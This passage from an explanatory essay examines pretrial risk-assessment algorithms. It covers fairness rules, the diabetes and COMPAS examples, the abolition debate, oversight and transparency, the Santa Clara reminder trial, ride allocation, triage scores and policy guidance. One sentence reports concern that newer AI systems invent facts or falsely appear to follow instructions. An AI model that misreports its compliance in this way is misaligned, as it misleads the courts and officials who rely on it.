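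*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), which Chohlas-Wood wrote with Madison Coots, Sharad Goel and Julian Nyarko, examines three popular rules for fair algorithms: hide traits such as race and sex from the model, make decisions at equal rates across groups, or make errors at equal rates. In 2020 Chohlas-Wood had argued only that unequal error rates are poor evidence of bias. In the 2023 paper, he and his colleagues argued that enforcing any of these rules can harm the people it is meant to protect.

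The main example is diabetes screening. A test takes the patient's time and money, so it is worthwhile only above a certain level of risk. At the same age and body mass index, Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients. A model that ignores race gives both the same score, which is too low for the Asian patients. As a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from.

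The other two rules cause harm because they require a higher cut-off for Asian patients than for white ones. To screen equal shares of each group, or to miss an equal share of each group's diabetes cases, a clinic would have to turn away some Asian patients who needed the test and screen some white patients who did not.

The clearest case in criminal justice is sex. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so tools that ignore sex tend to overstate women's risk and understate men's. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that courts may jail women who are much less likely to reoffend than their scores suggest. In the COMPAS data, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The PSA also leaves out sex, so a court that uses it should check whether its scores mean the same for women as for men.

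The medical example only partly applies to bail. A patient benefits from a needed test, but detention harms the defendant, and any benefit goes to other people. Relaxing the cut-off for Group A in the earlier example would help the members who went free. The argument that it would also harm Group A has to rest on the victims of crimes those members might commit. This is plausible, since Fogliato and colleagues found that most violent offences involve a victim and offender of the same race, but it means weighing one person's liberty against another's safety, which the diabetes example does not require.

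Chohlas-Wood and colleagues judge the three rules mainly by their results, but they concede that someone could reasonably treat a fairness rule as binding whatever its results. For instance, someone may believe it is wrong to base a decision about a person on race, even if a race-blind model gives some patients worse care. The researchers ask only that people who take this view acknowledge its drawbacks. Their concession also softens the 2020 reply to ProPublica, because valuing equal error rates for their own sake is a moral position that can't be refuted with arithmetic.

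The 2023 paper also gives label bias a larger role. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimates diabetes among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have seen a doctor. The researchers could correct for this with blood tests given to everyone in the survey. Courts have no equivalent test, because nobody records all the offences people commit.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this gap to dispute the idea that fairness requires a trade-off, which they say *Designing Equitable Algorithms* and other works promote. They argue that a fairness rule may appear to reduce accuracy only because researchers measure accuracy against biased arrests. When they forced a model of the COMPAS data to rate Black and other defendants high risk at nearly equal rates, its measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants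 and 4.5% for the rest.

They are right that this loss does not necessarily mean the adjusted model is worse at predicting real offences. But without data on real offences, they cannot show that it is any better. Their error counts are also hard to interpret. The reported rise in false positives among Black defendants, from 107 to 250, would mean that more harmless people were rated high risk, yet they describe the adjusted model as more likely to overlook high-risk Black defendants.

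### Should courts abandon the tools?

Some critics want to stop using RAIs altogether because the records behind them are biased. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, had promoted the tools for years as a way to replace cash bail and reduce jail populations. It withdrew its support in February 2020 in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. Some places that adopted the tools had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. The institute concluded that tools built on data shaped by structural racism deepen racial inequality, however they are designed.

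Its longer report, published that November, traces the bias through individual risk factors. In San Francisco, cases took an average of 90 days to resolve for Black defendants and 77.5 days for white defendants. A Black defendant is therefore more likely to still have an open case at the next arrest, and a pending charge adds three points to the PSA's score for new criminal arrest. This argument is stronger than the report's comparison of error rates in New York City. Among defendants there who were not rearrested, a hypothetical tool would have rated 23% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants as high risk, but different base rates could explain that gap, as in Broward County.

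The institute also objects to the label "high risk". In data from Kentucky, about 68% of people in the PSA's highest category for failure to appear came to court. Instead of the tools, the institute wants detention limited to a few serious charges, full hearings before anyone is detained, and practical help with getting to court. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* also calls for releasing most defendants without RAIs. Academics were divided. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, by Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, summarizes a statement against the tools signed by 27 researchers.

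In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson accepts much of this diagnosis but not the remedy. Mayson argues that all prediction projects the past into the future, so a judge's intuition will reproduce racial inequality just as an algorithm does. To reject algorithms in favour of judges is "to discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one". But if courts cannot measure the risk of serious crime without racial distortion, Mayson would not let them use that risk to justify coercion, or substitute the risk of any arrest because it is easier to measure. Courts therefore could not use the PSA's score for new criminal arrest to detain people, though they could still use it to decide who needs help.

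Mayson was also one of 19 scholars who endorsed an open letter replying to the institute. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) developed the letter into an article, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They point out that the law in most places already requires judges to consider the charge, criminal record and missed court dates, and that judges often do so in a few minutes. They argue that abolishing the tools would leave judges to weigh the same biased records by intuition, and that it is easier to inspect and correct a biased formula than a biased judge. They add that studies of other pretrial tools do not consistently repeat ProPublica's findings, and that some tools predict better for people of colour than for white people.

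Desmarais and colleagues also argue that a racial gap in detention after a court adopts a tool does not show that the tool widened the gap. Showing that would require a comparison with decisions made without the tool. This is a sound objection to some of the critics' evidence, but it does not show that the tools narrow the gap.

Desmarais and colleagues endorse the institute's call for narrow detention rules, proper hearings and practical support. The two sides of the abolition debate differ mainly over what would replace the tools. Desmarais and colleagues have the stronger argument if the laws stay the same and judges only lose the scores. If a state sharply limits who can be detained, most defendants will go home whatever their score, and a tool will matter much less. The trials in Dane County and Utah compared judges with and without the PSA under existing law, so they are evidence only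 about the first scenario.

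## How does Chohlas-Wood say courts should use the tools?

Chohlas-Wood ended the Brookings article with five recommendations. Most concern the RAIs that courts already have, for which courts must decide how much weight judges should give the score, who may inspect the formula and who checks the results. One is for data scientists to build a new kind of tool, which would estimate how much a defendant's risk would fall with help such as a text reminder.

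### Judges decide, and explain departures

Chohlas-Wood first recommends letting judges overrule the tool in unusual cases, though this may bring back some of the inconsistency that courts hoped to reduce. As a compromise, Chohlas-Wood suggests requiring judges who depart from the tool's recommendation to explain why in detail, which would make them think their reasons through.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that human oversight works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict only fully automated decisions, so an official could satisfy them by approving every result unread. Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green then reviewed research on how people use algorithms and found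 that they often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Judges in several places overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. (Chohlas-Wood cites a Kentucky study that found no uneven effect by race, so this may not happen everywhere.)

Green also argues that oversight rules create a false sense of security. Officials can adopt a flawed tool on the promise that judges will catch its mistakes, then blame the judges for the mistakes they miss.

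This weakens the case for relying on judges as a safeguard but does not refute Chohlas-Wood's specific proposal. Green lists written justification among the measures researchers still need to evaluate, and later research found that some judges improve on the algorithm.

Another problem with the proposal is that it makes following the tool less work than departing from it. In Dane County, most departures were more lenient than the PSA's recommendation, so the rule would mainly burden judges who wanted to release someone. In Utah, it would mainly burden judges who wanted to set bail. Before adopting the rule, a court should therefore check which way its judges usually depart.

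### Open formulas and the Loomis case

Second, Chohlas-Wood recommends that any algorithm used in high-stakes decisions be transparent, so that anyone with an interest in the case can see how it calculates risk. In the Loomis case, the defendant knew that COMPAS counted his sex and argued that this was discrimination. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that including sex made the predictions more accurate. But Loomis could not check how much his sex had changed his score, because he did not know the full structure of the model.

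The court did require COMPAS scores to come with a list of known concerns, and it said judges could use a score to inform a sentence but not to determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case it needs closer scrutiny than the court gave it.

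A later report from the research organisation RAND, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), goes beyond what the court required. It recommends that courts disclose in their findings when AI has informed a decision, and that defence lawyers get full access to the tool and its reasoning.

The main objection to relying on transparency is that people who can see how a model works may still miss its errors. Green cites one study in which transparency made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes, and others in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice. But these studies tested people who were using the advice to make a decision. A defence lawyer has a stronger motive to look for errors, and can ask for a correction if a conviction was miscounted. This protects the defendant only if a lawyer sees the score before the judge acts, which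 did not happen in the four Utah counties.

### Checks for harm to any group

Chohlas-Wood's third recommendation is that judges, prosecutors and data scientists examine every piece of data that goes into a tool, above all the outcome it predicts, for bias against any community. They should also test the tool's calibration and prefer models simple enough for experts to judge whether each factor makes sense. The designers of the two-item bail checklist made a similar judgment when they dropped unstable housing as a factor.

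Calibration tests cannot detect label bias, so courts have to rely on people to notice when the records are misleading. Chohlas-Wood's list of examiners leaves out defence lawyers and people who have been arrested. Chohlas-Wood also does not explain in the article how large a disparity should be before a court changes or drops a tool.

### Predicting what help would do

Current RAIs estimate how a defendant would behave if released without support. A judge who sees a low chance of appearance may conclude that jail is the only way to get the person to court. Chohlas-Wood's fourth recommendation is to build tools that also estimate the effect of supportive interventions, meaning help that makes misconduct less likely without jail. For court attendance, the effect is:

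effect of support = chance of appearing with support − chance of appearing without it

Consider two hypothetical defendants. Defendant A tends to forget dates. Defendant B remembers them but has nobody to look after a young child.

| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing without help | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of appearing with text reminders | 90% | 71% |
| Effect of reminders | 20 points | 1 point |

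A conventional RAI gives A and B the same score because each has a 30% chance of missing court. The new kind of tool would show the judge that reminders are likely to work for A, who could then go home. B needs something else, such as childcare.

The new information could hurt B. A judge who would have released both defendants might take the one-point effect as proof that help is useless and send B to jail. A judge could easily make this mistake with a tool that tested only reminders. The tool should therefore cover several kinds of help, and courts should not treat a weak response to one of them as a reason to detain someone. The Brookings article does not discuss this risk.

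These effects are also harder to estimate than ordinary risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help on the same court date. Researchers usually need a randomized trial to estimate them.

### The Santa Clara experiment

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran their trial of text reminders in Santa Clara County from May 2022 to August 2023. The participants were public defender clients facing charges that ranged from felonies to violations of supervision. The researchers assigned 2,898 of them to receive text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese. The other 2,811 received no automated reminders.

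| | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for missing the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one such warrant during the experiment | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed for missing court | 6.2% | 4.8% |

The last row counts clients with no new charges whom a judge jailed for missing a court date. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. But the messages cost only about 60 cents per defendant per case. If each client has one case, reminding the 70 or so clients needed to keep one person out of jail costs roughly $43, excluding setup costs.

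Earlier trials of text reminders gave mixed results. Two found large improvements in attendance, but only in cases involving misdemeanours and municipal violations. Two others found smaller improvements, and a trial with 946 defendants found slightly more warrants among those who got reminders, but all three of these results could have been due to chance. The Santa Clara experiment strengthens the case for reminders and extends it to a group that included people charged with felonies.

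The result is a good reason to send reminders to every client with a phone number. It is an average across all clients, so it does not show that an algorithm would improve the programme by choosing who gets reminders. At 60 cents a case, an office would save little by leaving people out. To find out who responds best, researchers would also need far more data. Detecting a 2.5-point difference in effect between two equal halves of the client list would take about four times as many clients as detecting an average effect of the same size.

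The experiment also shows how easy it is to confuse prediction with effect. About half of the clients assigned reminders replied to confirm that they would attend. Of those who confirmed, 2.9% got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who did not. Confirming is therefore a good predictor of attendance, but the people who confirmed might have come anyway. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether confirming helps.

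Reminders raise the chance of appearance by an average of 2.5 points, which would rarely change a judge's mind. This is a problem for the scenario in the Brookings article, where a judge releases a risky defendant after learning that reminders would "substantially increase" that chance. For the new tools to affect many release decisions, researchers would have to find defendants who respond much more strongly than average, or courts would have to offer more effective help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that reminders may not help people who lack transport or childcare, or who cannot leave work.

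### Who gets a scarce ride

Targeting matters more when help is expensive. The public defender's office in *Learning to be Fair* can afford rides to court for only some clients. Giving rides to the clients most likely to miss court may waste money, because some of them would miss it even with a ride. An office that wants the most appearances for its money would instead rank clients by effect per dollar:

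priority = (chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) ÷ cost of the ride

Suppose rides cost $5 a mile, the figure the researchers used. A ride for a client who lives 2 miles away costs $10. If it makes the client 20 percentage points more likely to appear in court, the office gains 2 points per dollar. A ride for a client who lives 10 miles away costs $50. If it makes that client 60 points more likely to appear, the office gains only 1.2 points per dollar. The first client gets priority even though a ride would help the second three times as much.

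Ranking clients by effect per dollar can disadvantage whole communities. Vietnamese residents of Santa Clara County tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents do. Using records from 22,283 cases, the researchers simulated a ride budget of about $80,000 and found that under this ranking, average spending would be $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

Their solution is to let officials state what they value before the algorithm allocates any rides. The method gives credit for each court appearance and subtracts a penalty when average spending on a group differs from the overall average. A larger penalty makes spending more equal but may lead to more missed court dates. Officials can also give extra credit for helping people who often encounter the police, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. Equal spending would not mean equal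 help, because the same money buys fewer rides for people who live farther away.

The simulation illustrates the conflict between efficiency and equality well, but it does not test whether some people respond to rides better than others, because the researchers assumed that everyone who got a ride would attend court. Under that assumption, the effect of a ride equals the client's risk of missing court without one, so dividing an ordinary risk estimate by the cost of the ride would produce the same ranking.

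A real office would have to learn the effects by experiment. The researchers propose adjusting who gets rides as results come in. In their simulations, this approach gave participants better outcomes than a conventional randomized trial did, and often identified a good policy sooner.

### Triage scores

In June 2026, Imai and colleagues published a separate proposal with the same core idea. Their "triage score" would take account of how a defendant would behave under each decision open to the judge. In the simplest version, the judge either sets cash bail or does not, and defendants fall into four types:

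| Type | Rearrested without cash bail? | Rearrested with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A conventional RAI estimates the chance that a defendant will be rearrested if released without bail. It doesn't distinguish people whom bail would keep from being rearrested from those who would be rearrested either way. If two groups of 100 defendants each include 30 people who would be rearrested without bail, both groups have a 30% risk, even if bail would prevent rearrest for 25 of those people in one group and only 5 in the other. A triage score can also account for the harm of imposing bail on someone who would not have been rearrested without it.

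Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because the judge makes only one decision. Imai and colleagues address this by limiting how the score combines the values of different outcomes, so that they need only the chance of rearrest under each decision. They must also assume that they have accounted for everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most places, because the researchers had the same files as the judges.

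The two proposals differ in emphasis. Chohlas-Wood wanted tools to point judges towards help, such as a ride to court. The simplest triage score compares bail with no bail, so it could show that bail is pointless for a particular defendant but not that a ride would work. Imai and colleagues allow for more than two options and mention support and monitoring as conditions of release, but they offer a framework for evaluating decisions and have not built a score for courts to use.

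### Evaluation in use

Chohlas-Wood says the fifth recommendation, to evaluate every algorithm as it comes into use, is perhaps the most important because people may react to a new tool in ways its designers did not expect. Even a perfectly fair tool can do a great deal of harm if judges cite it mainly when they want to punish people of colour, while an inaccurate tool that judges ignore does little. Chohlas-Wood therefore wants monitoring to begin when a court introduces a tool and continue routinely.

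Green thinks this starts too late. He wants agencies to publish evidence that a tool improves human decisions, and to win public approval, before they adopt it. That would protect defendants from an untested tool, but a court cannot learn everything in advance. Judges in Dane County and Utah reacted differently to the same PSA, which a test of the formula alone could not have predicted. A small randomized pilot would partly satisfy both authors and give clearer results than routine monitoring.

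### The task force and the call for a moratorium

Chohlas-Wood has since helped write broader guidance. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, lists Chohlas-Wood as a member of its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which also includes judges, police leaders, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. The members publish collectively, so Chohlas-Wood may not hold every view in the group's documents.

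The Council on Criminal Justice's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls for AI that is safe and reliable, confidential and secure, effective and helpful, fair and just, and democratic and accountable. The council's task force distinguishes simple checklists, which people can easily audit, from more complex systems such as machine-learning risk assessments, which need more oversight. The PSA uses fixed points, so it works like a checklist.

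In March 2026, the task force turned these principles into a step-by-step guide, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*. The guide treats any AI system that influences pretrial release as likely to pose a substantial risk, even if its formula is simple, but lets agencies decide whether a particular tool counts as AI. Warren and colleagues, who wrote their report for the task force, acknowledge that experts disagree about which tools count, but they include pretrial RAIs.

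Several of the guide's safeguards resemble Chohlas-Wood's recommendations from 2020. Agencies should record every override and the reason for it, and publish how often overrides happen. For substantial-risk systems, they should also have independent experts validate the tool, reassess it every year and give people a way to challenge decisions it influenced. The guide is voluntary, and its main text does not recommend tools that predict the effect of support. Agencies that follow it must consider alternatives to AI, which could include sending reminders to everyone.

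The guide is stricter than the Brookings article in saying that agencies should generally avoid a substantial-risk system with little proven benefit, even with safeguards. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix D* (2026) explains that a tool's risk should be compared with that of current practice. A tool may reduce risk if it exposes hidden bias, but may increase it if it makes recommendations where judges now have fuller discretion. This comparison gives courts a starting point for judging disparities, which Chohlas-Wood's third recommendation lacked. Warren and colleagues add that agencies should not expand their use of risk assessments until they have reliable audits, human oversight and ways to correct harm.

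The Center for Justice Innovation, a New York organisation that works on court reform, took a stricter position in 2025. *A Line in the Sand*, by Adler, Antoine and Varshney, calls for a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. Many of its reasons concern newer systems that invent facts or falsely appear to follow instructions. A nine-factor checklist like the PSA can't do either, and the paper calls pretrial risk assessment "an earlier technology", so it is unclear whether the moratorium would cover the PSA.

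Adler and colleagues would limit the new tools that Chohlas-Wood wants. They would rule out AI in deciding whether to detain or release someone, but would let case managers use it to match people with services and housing. Under their rule, a public defender could use an algorithm to decide which clients get a ride to court, but a judge could not use the same estimate to decide whom to release. The task force would allow both uses if the court showed a real benefit and put the safeguards in place.
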